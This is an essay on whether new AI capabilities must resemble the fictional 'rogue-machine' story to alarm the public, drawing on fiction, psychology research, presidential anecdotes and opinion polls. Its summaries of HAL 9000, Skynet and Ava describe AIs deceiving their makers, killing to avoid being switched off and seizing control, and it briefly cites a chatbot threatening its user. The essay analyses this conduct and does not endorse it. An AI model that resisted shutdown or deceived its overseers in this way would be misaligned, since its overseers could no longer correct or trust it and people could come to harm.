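# Familiar stories of dangerous AI, and whether a new capability must fit one to cause public concern

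## The familiar stories of dangerous machines and what it means to fit one

For about a century, plays, novels and films about artificial intelligence (AI) have kept returning to one plot. People build a thinking machine to serve them, the machine comes to want something else, and people die. According to one common account of public opinion, people worry about a new AI system if it reminds them of the films and otherwise take little notice. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins, beat champions at the board game Go or make pictures on request look nothing like the killer computers in films, and they seem to have frightened fewer people than the talking chatbots that followed. This is only weak evidence for the account, because chatbots also differed from those programs in other ways, such as having far more users.

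### The stories

The word *robot* comes from *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, and is based on *robota*, Czech for forced labour. In the play, an island factory makes artificial workers so cheaply that the world economy comes to depend on them. They rebel, storm the factory and kill everyone there except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. He appears to be the last human alive. The factory makes the robots from synthetic flesh, so they are not machines in the modern sense, and a visitor mistakes one for a human secretary.

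In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), by the director Stanley Kubrick and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, HAL 9000 is the computer that runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter. It chats with the crew in a soft, calm voice and beats one of them at chess. Then it reports a fault in an antenna that seems to be working. The two astronauts who are awake, Bowman and Poole, shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, but it reads their lips. It kills Poole, locks Bowman out of the ship and cuts off life support to the crew members in hibernation. Bowman gets back in and removes HAL's modules one at a time. The film leaves HAL's motives open. In Clarke's novel, HAL has orders to report information accurately but also to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole, and killing the crew would remove the need to lie to them.

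Skynet, in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), is a defence network that a company builds for the American military. It becomes intelligent, concludes that all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war. In the first sequel, the war begins on 29 August 1997, after Skynet becomes self-aware and its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet responds by firing missiles at Russia, expecting Russia to fire back. Skynet hardly ever appears on screen, and audiences instead remember the Terminator, the humanlike killing machine it sends back in time to murder the mother of the future resistance leader.

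*The Matrix* (1999), by the Wachowskis, begins long after machines have defeated humanity. The machines keep humans in pods, draw energy from their bodies and pacify them with a simulation of life in 1999. In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), a programmer visits his employer's house to judge whether Ava, a robot with a woman's face, has a mind. Ava wins him over, kills the employer, who built her, with another robot's help, and leaves the programmer locked in the house.

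The familiar stories of dangerous machines follow much the same plot. A machine that people made for their own purposes acquires aims of its own, defies its makers and harms people. We can call this the *rogue-machine story*. The number of people killed ranges from one or two to nearly everyone. In two of the most famous versions, the violence starts when someone tries to turn the machine off.

The pattern is older than computers. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, surveyed it in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, published in 2018 with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge. The report draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, so it is a summary of informed opinion and not a systematic review. It treats Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) as the model for these stories, even though Frankenstein's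 creature is biological. Intelligent machines had not always been so threatening: the golden attendants of the smith-god Hephaestus in the *Iliad* are faithful servants. Control came up repeatedly in discussion of the modern stories, and one analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles found control, or the loss of it, to be a recurring motif in films about AI. *From Homer to HAL*, a University of Cambridge feature on the same project, describes two versions of the fear. People may fail to master a tool, or the tool may acquire agency and turn against them. The rogue-machine story is the second version.

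Its success has practical causes. As the Royal Society points out, stories need conflict, films need bodies to show on screen, and studios like to fund films that resemble earlier hits. Newspapers in a hurry use the same images, and many British outlets illustrate articles about AI safety with the Terminator.

Still, fiction contains many other kinds of AI. Wright (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, summarises a computational analysis in which Hirotaka Osawa and five colleagues sorted fictional AI into four types. The most common was a humanlike character that talks, learns and acts independently in society, usually as a metaphor for people. The others were automatic machines that cannot adapt and often do damage as a result, "buddies" that help with human tasks or extend human thinking, and infrastructure that runs a facility in the background.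 A humanlike AI need not be rebellious, so these categories do not measure how common the rogue-machine story is. The analysis may help explain why speech matters so much, because language ability and a humanlike figure both made a fictional AI seem more intelligent. Wright also mentions opening public talks by steering the audience away from killer robots and Skynet, which suggests that audiences arrive with those stories in mind.

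The familiar stories of dangerous machines are partly regional. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), a press notice for a report, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a friendly robot cat from Japanese fiction.

### Scripts, frames and two kinds of concern

Roger Schank, a computer scientist, and Robert Abelson, a psychologist, developed the idea of a script in *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977). Their best-known example is a meal in a restaurant. If people hear that Mary went to a restaurant, ordered soup and left a large tip, they will assume that a waiter brought the soup and that Mary ate it, because they already know the roles and the order in which things happen.

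A *script* is a familiar sequence of roles and events that people use to make sense of a new case. Someone who knows the rogue-machine script and hears that an AI system ignored an instruction may assume a motive and a next step that aren't in the news item. The comparison with restaurants is imperfect, because people learn the restaurant script by eating in restaurants, whereas nobody has lived through a robot uprising. A script that people know only from fiction may have less influence on what they expect to happen, even if it shapes what they can picture.

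*Script fit* is the number of features of the rogue-machine story that a real capability or event shows. It depends on what the system does, not on how journalists describe it. Their description is a *frame*, a way of presenting an issue that stresses some features and suggests a judgement. Climate change is an example the Royal Society also uses. Geoengineering looks like a natural answer if a speaker presents climate change as a problem of technology, but if the speaker presents it as an environmental problem, the answer seems to lie in politics and in how people live. A newspaper that prints a picture of the Terminator next to a story about hospital software is using a frame that evokes the rogue-machine story, but the picture doesn't increase the software's script fit.

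"Concern" also has two meanings here. *General concern* is any kind of worry about AI, which a pollster can measure by asking whether AI will do more harm than good. *Catastrophic concern* is worry that AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People can have either without the other. An illustrator who expects to lose commissions to an image generator may be very concerned in the general sense without ever having thought about extinction. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at a few per cent, worry a lot about it, and still tell the pollster that AI will probably do more good than harm.

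### A six-point checklist

This report compares real systems with the story using the checklist of features below, which was made for this purpose and does not come from the literature. Each feature scores one point, and HAL is the worked example.

| Feature of the rogue-machine story | HAL in *2001* |
|---|---|
| It speaks or seems to have a mind | Converses with the crew, plays chess, talks about the importance of the mission |
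| It has aims of its own | Puts the mission above the lives of the crew, which nobody told it to do |
| It deceives or defies its makers | Reads the astronauts' lips while they think they are speaking in private; refuses to let Bowman back in |
| It escapes or resists being switched off | Kills to prevent its disconnection |
| It has power over people or weapons | Runs the doors, the pods and the life support |
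| There are human victims | Poole and the hibernating crew |

HAL scores six out of six, as expected, since it is one of the characters the checklist came from. Only the point about aims requires thought, because humans gave HAL its mission and, in the novel, the contradictory orders that led to the killings. The sensible rule seems to be that an aim is the system's own if its makers did not ask for it, and that this includes a method they would have forbidden. HAL's makers wanted the mission to succeed, but not through killing, so HAL gets the point.

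A very dark story can still score low. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, humanity depends on and worships a vast system that then fails. The system has power over people and its failure has victims, but it does not plot, rebel or resist anyone, so two points is about right. Among lighter examples, C-3PO, the fussy translator robot in *Star Wars*, gets one point for talking and arguably no others.

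The checklist has some faults. It gives every feature the same weight, with no evidence that the public does. Two of the features overlap, because a machine that resists being switched off is also defying its makers. Anyone who scores real systems today also knows already which ones alarmed people, and will be tempted to find the features in those systems.

Power and victims pose the most serious difficulty, because a machine that controls weapons and has killed someone would frighten even people who had never seen a film. If high-scoring events turn out to cause more concern, that may be only because they were more dangerous. Danger is then a *confound*, meaning another difference between two cases that could explain the result as well as the difference under study. The best evidence about the influence of fiction therefore comes from features that do no harm by themselves, above all a voice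 and the appearance of a mind.

### Necessary, sufficient, or only a matter of direction

The claim that the public fears AI because of *The Terminator* could mean at least three different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

One meaning is that fit is *necessary* for concern, so an advance that does not resemble the rogue-machine story will not worry the public, however dangerous it is. A single clear case of widespread worry over a low-scoring system would refute this, but the kind of case needed depends on the kind of concern. For general concern, a system that people dislike for ordinary reasons, such as lost jobs, is enough. Refuting the claim for catastrophic concern takes a system that people expect to cause mass death even though it has no voice or will of its own, such as a tool that helps someone design a virus. A defender could reply that the public *saw*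 a rogue machine in the low-scoring system. If that reply is always available, no observation can count against the claim, so researchers have to score each system on what it does, before they look at the polls.

The claim could also mean that fit is *sufficient*, so that an event that matches the story will make people worry. An event that scores five or six and that most people heard about would count against this claim if opinion did not change afterward. An incident that only specialists followed would not test it. If worry rose after a widely known, high-scoring event, that would be consistent with the claim but would not establish it, for the reason already given about weapons and victims.

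The more modest meaning is that fit *only steers* concern. Resemblance to fiction affects what people worry about, while many other things determine whether they worry at all. On this view, an image generator leads to arguments about forgery and artists' incomes, while a system that resists shutdown leads to talk of human extinction. Catastrophic concern should then rise with script fit while general concern stays roughly level. The claim would be in doubt if people reported the same mix of worries about high-scoring and low-scoring systems, or if the total amount of worry rose and fell with the score. Even if the stronger claims fail, this one could also be wrong, since fit might make no difference at all.

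The cases that come to mind first don't help us choose between these claims. A protein-structure program with a low score that worried few people is consistent with both necessity and sufficiency, and so is a talking chatbot with a higher score that worried many. The informative cases are those in which the score and the level of concern don't match.

Public concern about genetically modified crops, an example from outside AI, seems to fit the familiar stories poorly. According to the Royal Society, opposition focused on corporate control, globalism and the legacy of colonialism, as well as safety. No film about dangerous crops had prepared the public to worry. But opponents did call the products "Frankenfood", so the Frankenstein story was not entirely absent. It is hard to say whether the label created any worry or only named worry that people already had.

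Few authors explicitly claim that a new capability must fit a familiar story to cause public concern. The Royal Society does not, since it attributes public perceptions of AI to people's own experience of existing applications as well as to prevalent stories. If experience can cause concern, no story is strictly required. But the Royal Society comes close to the weaker claim that fitting a story makes concern more likely. It argues that biased decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure are harder to turn into a compelling narrative, and that too much attention to implausible robots could overshadow them. One counterexample cannot refute this weaker claim. That would take a series of cases with both high and low scores for fit, and some account of what else differed between them.

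## The view that alarm needs a recognisable story

People hear about far more dangers than they have time to think through, and they judge most of them without data. The familiar story of a rogue machine lets them make sense of a news item about AI in seconds. A danger that fits no familiar story takes work to understand, and most people have no reason to do that work. On this view, a warning about an unfamiliar danger fails, however good the evidence, because listeners can't picture the danger.

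Research in psychology and sociology describes several processes that could produce this result. Most of this research was not about AI, so applying it to AI is an inference. Two examples make that inference easier to check. One is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It is a *narrow tool*, an AI system that does one kind of task. The other is a chatbot that threatens its user, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did in early 2023.

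### From a story to a worry

The first process concerns memory. In *Availability*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) argued that people judge how common or likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people listened to a recording of sixteen pairs of personality traits. Some pairs went together naturally, such as *alert* and *witty*, and others did not, such as *lucky* and *discreet*, but both kinds came up equally often. Given the first trait, listeners recalled the second for 41% of the natural pairs and 19% of the others. A separate group made a small but systematic error, judging that the natural pairs had come up more often.

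People make similar errors about real dangers. The Read the Sequences essay *Availability* describes a 1978 study by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and three colleagues. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought murder was more common than suicide, although suicide was twice as common. An obvious explanation is that people talk more about murders.

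There are, however, no past robot uprisings from which people could judge how likely one is. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge events that seem unique by trying to construct a scenario leading from the present to the event. The event seems probable if one compelling scenario comes to mind, and impossible or very unlikely if none does. People consider only the simplest scenarios, and once they have found one, they may struggle to think of others. Tversky and Kahneman added that many readers must have noticed that accidental nuclear war seemed more likely after they saw a film about it. This is very close to the claim about AI films, but it relies on everyday experience, not an experimental result.

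When a chatbot threatens someone, anyone who knows *The Terminator* can imagine how a catastrophe might follow. To imagine one involving AlphaFold, they would have to think of a person who wants to start a pandemic, uses predicted protein structures to alter a virus, makes the virus in a laboratory and releases it. A biologist might find this compelling, but most people will never think of it. We can't judge which scenario is more likely by which is easier to imagine.

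The second process is that people recognise harm more easily when somebody does it. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, argue that moral judgement rests on a mental template of two minds, an agent who intends something and a victim who suffers it. The idea builds on an earlier survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. According to Harvard's *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007), respondents rated the mental capacities of 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot. The ratings varied along two dimensions, *agency* (the capacity to plan and control oneself) and *experience* (the capacity to feel things such as pain and fear). *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* summarises the result for robots as moderate agency and low experience. If so, people can more easily cast a robot as the one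 who does harm, as the rogue-machine story requires, than as the one who suffers it.

A chatbot's threat seems to reveal an intention, and the user is the obvious victim. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. If someone used it to make a weapon, people would blame that person, not the program.

Intentions do not settle every moral judgement, though, and blaming someone is different from fearing them. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, say that beliefs about minds affect moral judgement most directly when they concern the wrongdoer's mind, and that this route is the best studied. Their chapter also discusses when such beliefs do not matter.

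In *It's The End Of The World As We Know It*, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert (2006) argued that people were not more frightened of climate change because human brains evolved to respond to threats with four features: somebody intends them, they offend moral feelings, they are immediate, and they arrive suddenly. Anthrax killed almost nobody each year and influenza killed between a quarter and half a million people, yet anthrax caused more worry because anthrax attacks are deliberate. A chatbot's threat has all four features. Misuse of AlphaFold would also be deliberate and immoral, but it is a future danger, and the program's ordinary work has none of the four features.

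Gilbert was writing a humorous newspaper essay and reported no experiment. The effects of his four features are also hard to separate, since a danger without a villain can still be sudden and immediate. Covid-19 frightened many people in 2020, although a virus has no intentions. Intent probably makes alarm more likely, but the pandemic suggests that alarm does not require it.

Slovic pointed out in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that a train crash can kill many people without much wider effect, because people understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system, such as a nuclear reactor, can cause alarm and have enormous effects if people take it as a sign of worse to come. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody at the time but did great damage to the nuclear industry.

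Similarly, a chatbot's threat may hurt no one, yet people can reasonably wonder what a more capable version would do. A wrong prediction from AlphaFold mostly suggests that a biologist should check the structure. The rogue-machine story could matter a lot here, because people see a small event as the start of something larger only if they have an idea of what might follow. But Slovic's explanation requires only a technology that people don't understand, not fiction. We can't use Three Mile Island to decide which explanation is right, because *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident.

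News coverage determines which events reach the public and in what form. In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced how American media had presented nuclear power since 1945. They argued that a frame has an advantage when it echoes an existing cultural theme. Early coverage presented nuclear power as progress. A later frame, which they called "runaway", presented it as a technology that people had unleashed and could no longer control. Their explanation also included the efforts of interested groups and the working habits of journalists.

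Journalists can easily fit a threatening chatbot into the familiar story of runaway AI. AlphaFold also fitted a familiar story, that of a scientific breakthrough that will lead to new medicines. That hopeful story may explain the public's calm about AlphaFold better than the lack of a frightening one does.

Officials also use familiar images. Reynolds (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, collects examples from the American military. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" and asked how anyone would know what was in an armed machine's mind. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators". The same film can thus illustrate both the fear that one's own machines will rebel and Work's almost opposite worry about falling behind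 a rival. Like the Royal Society, Reynolds thinks such talk draws attention away from more mundane uses of AI, in this case the processing of data to choose targets.

These processes can reinforce one another, because an event that people can easily picture gets more coverage, which makes the next such event easier to picture. A danger without a story never enters this cycle. This is a good reason to expect that fitting a familiar script helps a danger get noticed, but it doesn't show that the fit is necessary. Only the claim that events seem very unlikely when no scenario comes to mind comes close to implying that, and a scenario can come from history, an expert or a person's own job as well as from a film.

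### Two presidents and two films

Presidents receive expert briefings on most dangers, so if one became worried only after seeing a film, that would be good evidence that alarm needs a recognisable story. Journalists have said this happened to Ronald Reagan and Joe Biden, but the evidence is much stronger for Reagan.

In *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into the computer of NORAD, the military command that watches for attacks on North America, and nearly starts a nuclear war. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. According to Kaplan's *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), Reagan described the plot to his security advisers and 16 members of Congress the following Wednesday, then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later Vessey replied that "the problem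 is much worse than you think". Fifteen months after asking, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on computer security.

Kaplan relied on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library. Later retellings take the exchange with Vessey from his book, so they don't confirm it independently. But Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was at the screening, confirms in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* that Reagan saw the film and later raised it with members of Congress. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) reports that lawmakers also watched clips from the film at hearings on the need for a law against hacking.

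The case is impressive because the warning was already sixteen years old. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, wrote a paper explaining how outsiders could break into networked computers and steal secret files. Officials took little notice. Ware later advised the *WarGames* screenwriters, and the film got officials' attention in one evening.

However, Reagan's question would probably not have led to a directive if the experts had called the plot nonsense. Vessey could answer within a week because Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who handled the question, knew that American intelligence had been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems for years. Weinberg also rejects the larger claim that films shaped Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union, because Reagan had formed his views on both much earlier.

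Reagan needed a story to notice the danger, but the one he took from *WarGames* was about a boy breaking into computers by modem rather than a rogue machine. Although the film includes a military AI that almost starts a war, Reagan asked about human intruders, and the directive dealt with spies, terrorists and criminals.

The Biden case is much weaker. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. He had recently watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI called the Entity. Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" him to sign.

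The claim goes further than the report it seems to be based on. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, interviewed Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who watched the film with Biden. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. The film may have added to Biden's concern, but there is no sign that he needed it to become concerned. Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings before officials drafted the order, including one with civil society groups in June, before the film reached cinemas. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second sample. He gave priority to labelling AI-generated content and worried about older people falling for calls that imitate a relative's voice, a fraud that people commit using AI as a tool.

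Both men were also unusual viewers. A worried president can change policy while the public stays calm, so neither case shows how a film affects public concern.

### What sixty students could picture

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. ChatGPT came out between the two waves. They wanted people without expert knowledge, so they excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and anyone with a job in computing. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

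The study separates what people can picture happening (*imagination*) from what they think is likely (*expectation*). Interviewers asked each student to imagine a very negative and a very positive future with robots and AI, regardless of how likely either was. In another part of the interview, they asked what the student expected.

Fifty of the 60 interviewees mentioned science fiction without being prompted. Eight students said it had not influenced them, but seven of them referred to it anyway. About a third of the sample used a title as shorthand, as in "Like the Matrix!", and assumed that the interviewer would know the rest. Many first thought of *The Terminator*, whose plot they knew from jokes, memes and conversation even if they had not watched it. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

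Students readily described negative futures in detail, including uprisings, machine dictatorships and people who no longer had any purpose. More than half said that the negative future was easier to talk about than the positive one. Students hoped for better healthcare or less housework, but most gave short, abstract descriptions of a positive future or described a present-day home with more gadgets. Few could name a hopeful film. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and attribute it largely to a shortage of positive stories.

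So far, this is what the view predicts, but the students' expectations did not fit it as well. Most thought the films exaggerated, and they put the darkest futures 100 to 200 years away, if they thought such things would happen at all. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Nearly all the others found some truth in it, exaggerated for effect, and thought milder versions of the same problems could be real.

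The films also influenced students in the second wave less. By then many students had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they based more of their expectations on that experience. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. A few, however, found the films more plausible because a machine could already converse so fluently.

Sixty students in one city cannot represent the public, as Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge. Young and educated people may be less afraid of AI than others. Hungarian popular culture also depends heavily on Hollywood, so the results may not carry over to countries with other stories about robots. The two waves included different people, and other things besides ChatGPT changed between them. The method may also have inflated the role of films, because students who have to invent a terrible future with robots on the spot,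 regardless of how likely it is, will naturally think of a film.

Even so, the interviews show that people can easily imagine a danger without worrying about it, which is the main weakness of the view. The students could picture a robot war clearly and still thought it improbable and remote. Someone who places the machine uprising in the twenty-second century may not worry about it, but may worry about whether a translation degree will lead to a job, a fear that doesn't depend on any film. Some people may even take a danger less seriously because it sounds like a film.

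Defenders of the view can fairly reply that without the films, the students might have put the uprising a thousand years away, or never have thought of it. People can also fear something they believe is improbable, as nervous flyers do. The interviews can't rule out either possibility, because they included no comparison group that had grown up without these stories and didn't measure how worried anyone was. Measuring the films' effect on attitudes calls for experiments in which some people see the fiction and others do not.

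## The view that other stories can carry the alarm

A thief is as easy to fear as a rogue machine, and for the same psychological reasons. People can easily recall thefts, a thief intends harm, and the victim is obvious. If a new AI system seems to steal, people can understand the danger in seconds without thinking of HAL.

A second view is that concern about AI doesn't need the rogue-machine story, because people already know many other stories about harm. Some are about machines that take workers' jobs. In the American folk song about John Henry, a railway labourer races a steam drill, wins, and dies of the effort. Others are about forgers, thieves, cheats and powerful tools in bad hands. Stories of the last kind are at least as old as Plato, who wrote of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen and kill the king. Neither the ring nor the drill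 has aims of its own, and in most of these stories the villain is a person.

People also know these stories from life, unlike the story of the rogue machine. Most people have lost a job or been cheated, or know someone who has, so these stories should affect what people expect to happen as well as what they can picture. That fits the Budapest interviews, in which the later students talked more about misinformation and lost jobs.

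On this view, whether a capability fits the rogue-machine story affects only what people worry about. The view risks being true by definition, because almost any complaint about AI will match some old story. It is testable only if it predicts which worries a particular system will cause. For instance, a program that imitates artists should make people worry about theft and lost income, and hardly at all about extinction.

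### Image generators in 2022

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022. A user typed a description, such as an astronaut riding a horse, and within seconds the program produced several pictures in the style of a photograph, an oil painting or a pencil sketch. It could also replace part of an existing picture or make variations on it. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released that August, did much the same, but anyone could download it and run it on a good home computer. OpenAI could block requests for realistic pictures of politicians, while Stability AI had no such control over copies on other people's machines.

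Both programs often got hands and lettering wrong but were still useful, and Stable Diffusion had more than 10 million daily users by September 2022. Image generators score zero on the six-point checklist, or one if an artist who loses commissions counts as a victim.

The public argument about them still became heated, and it closely followed the older stories. Artists said companies were already using generated pictures in place of their work. They also accused the developers of theft, because the programs had learned from pictures collected from the internet without the artists' consent and could copy an artist's style. A group of artists sued several developers, and Getty Images, which licenses stock photographs, also sued. When a generated picture won first prize in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, some observers called the winner a cheat, but he replied that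 he had broken no rules.

The fear of forgery grew as AI-generated pictures improved. In March 2023 many people mistook a generated image of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat for a real photograph. That image was harmless, but people could easily imagine harmful ones, such as a faked picture of a crime or a sexual image of a real person.

Robots did appear in some of the coverage. One *New York Times* story said that they were "coming for artists", which sounds like *The Terminator*, but the danger it described was to artists' work, the same kind of worry as in the song about John Henry.

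Image generators are therefore good evidence against the claim that a capability must fit the rogue-machine story to cause general concern, but weaker evidence that the older stories caused the concern. Losing income is enough to worry an illustrator, with or without an older story. People who don't make pictures for a living are a better test of the stories' influence because they have less at stake.

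### An experiment with four tweets

In December 2022, researchers surveyed 1,035 American adults online about image generators. They randomly assigned each person to see one of four real tweets or none, then asked for their opinions. Suhail Doshi, the founder of an image-generation company, wrote the first tweet, and the artist R. J. Palmer wrote the second. The other two came from news organisations.

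The table compares each group with the people who saw no tweet. Answers ran from 0 to 4. "Borderline" means that if the tweet had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large 7 or 8 times in 100.

| Tweet | Message | Support for AI art | Belief that generators will take artists' jobs and steal their styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi | Making AI art is real art and takes effort | Up 0.23 | No clear change |
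| Palmer | The pictures look entirely human-made, and he is extremely concerned | Down 0.28 | Up 0.18 (borderline) |
| CNN | Artists are furious that developers used their work to train AI | Down 0.16 (borderline) | No clear change |
| *New York Times* | The Colorado winner's critics call it cheating; he says he broke no rules | No clear change | No clear change |

A single tweet could thus change people's approval of AI art by about a quarter of a point. It changed their beliefs about jobs and theft much less. The only clear difference in those beliefs was between the people who saw Palmer's tweet and those who saw Doshi's.

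Many people probably held those beliefs before the survey began. In the whole sample, 51% agreed that image generators would take jobs from human artists and 47% that they would steal artists' styles, while 21% disagreed with each statement. Most of those who agreed were presumably not artists, so concern for their own income can't explain the result. This is what we would expect if people were applying stories they already knew.

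However, the researchers named both fears in their questions and didn't ask about machines getting out of control, so the results don't show which fear people would have raised first. People can also expect a harm without worrying about it. More people supported the development of image generators (36%) than opposed it (20%), and support for AI art was almost unrelated to the belief that it would hurt artists (a correlation of −0.05).

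That helps explain why frequent viewers of science fiction were both more supportive of AI art and more worried about it. Compared with people who rarely or never watched the genre, they scored 0.39 points higher on support for AI art and 0.21 points higher on the belief that image generators would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. The researchers suggest that viewers may take both hopes and fears from science fiction, which includes helpful machines, such as the android Data in *Star Trek*, as well as Skynet. Hollywood had made no prominent film about an image generator, so any influence must have come from more general ideas about AI.

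A more ordinary explanation is that people who like science fiction are interested in technology and have firmer opinions about it. People who followed technology news closely showed the same double pattern more strongly, and both groups held stronger opinions in general. The analysis allowed for how closely people followed technology news, but someone can be interested in technology without following the news. Nobody was assigned to watch science fiction, so we can't tell from the survey whether watching it changed people's opinions.

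Palmer's tweet reduced support for AI art more among people who watched a lot of science fiction, which complicates the second view a little. Perhaps the genre makes people readier to accept any warning about AI, even one about artists' work. But the researchers also checked whether technology news or political ideology changed the effect of the tweets, and found no evidence that either did. With several such checks, one may well come out positive by luck.

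### Four hopes and four fears

Image generators could be a special case, since many people see art as part of what makes us human. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) covered AI as a whole in an older survey, *Scary Robots*. They asked a nationally representative sample of the British public about eight common stories of what AI will do, four hopeful and four fearful. The stories came from earlier work by Cave and Dihal, who had paired each hope with a corresponding fear.

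| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI helps people live longer | Dehumanisation: people lose what makes them human |
| Ease: machines do the work | Obsolescence: nobody needs human workers |
| Gratification: machines satisfy every desire | Alienation: people prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners military power | Uprising: the machines turn on people |

Only the last of the four fears is the rogue-machine story. *Public sentiments on the fourth industrial revolution* (2024), which uses the same scheme, connects the pair containing that fear with military uses of AI and the immortality pair with medicine. So even in a list drawn largely from fiction, which fear comes up depends partly on where AI is used.

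The British respondents were most familiar with stories about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. This is striking because a quarter of them thought AI simply meant robots, and one might expect those people to think of the Terminator first.

Knowing a story is different from fearing it, but respondents were anxious about most of the eight. Only the hopes that AI would make life easier and that it would make life longer caused more excitement than concern. Greater military power, which the scheme counts as a hope, worried people more than it excited them. That worry seems to fit the story of a powerful tool in bad hands, since a weapon that its owner fully controls can still frighten other people. Respondents also felt unable to influence how AI developed. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024)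 summarises their reasons as the power of governments and corporations, so they felt powerless against other people.

The survey predates both Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT, so it describes the views the British public held before these systems appeared. It also gave respondents a set of stories instead of letting them name their own fears. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), a later American study, collected fears and hopes from 330 people in an open-ended format and sorted the answers into themes. The researchers chose the participants to match the American population by age, sex, ethnicity and political views. Fewer jobs came up 144 times, irresponsible use by countries or businesses 66 times and misinformation 55 times. AI becoming uncontrollable came fourth, with 49 mentions, and AI gaining consciousness had 19. Those last two themes make up about one in seven of all the fears listed.

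Surveys from other places and years had similar results. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, found that concerns centred on lost jobs, privacy and loss of control. Loss of control is on that list, so the public does fear a rogue machine, but it isn't the fear people mention most.

### The machine or the person using it

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 52% of American adults said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction. Most of the rest gave no opinion.

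This result is more impressive because Quinnipiac ran the poll after prominent warnings about rogue agents, when the rogue-machine story should have been especially easy to recall. Even so, about three people chose the human villain for every two who chose the machine.

A forced-choice question doesn't measure how worried people are about the option they reject. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll from 16 to 18 September that covered the two dangers separately. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. The order matched the Quinnipiac poll, but the CBS result also shows that many people have both fears.

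For example, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), which reports on another poll, includes an interview with Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota. His main worry was losing his job, and he described self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. Then he brought up *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", and said people relate to it. In the poll, about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

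People also have clear ideas about who the human villains might be. In a CBS News poll from May 2026, large majorities thought AI companies were promoting AI use in order to gain power and replace workers. According to Quinnipiac, 74% of adults had little or no trust in those companies' leaders. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports a Gallup survey in which nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years.

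The September CBS poll also found optimism about what AI would do for medicine and science, and six in ten people in the Gallup survey expected it to improve American scientific research. So people seem to judge AI by what they think others will do with it, rather than fearing all of it because of the label "AI" or because of films. This may partly explain why AlphaFold caused so little alarm.

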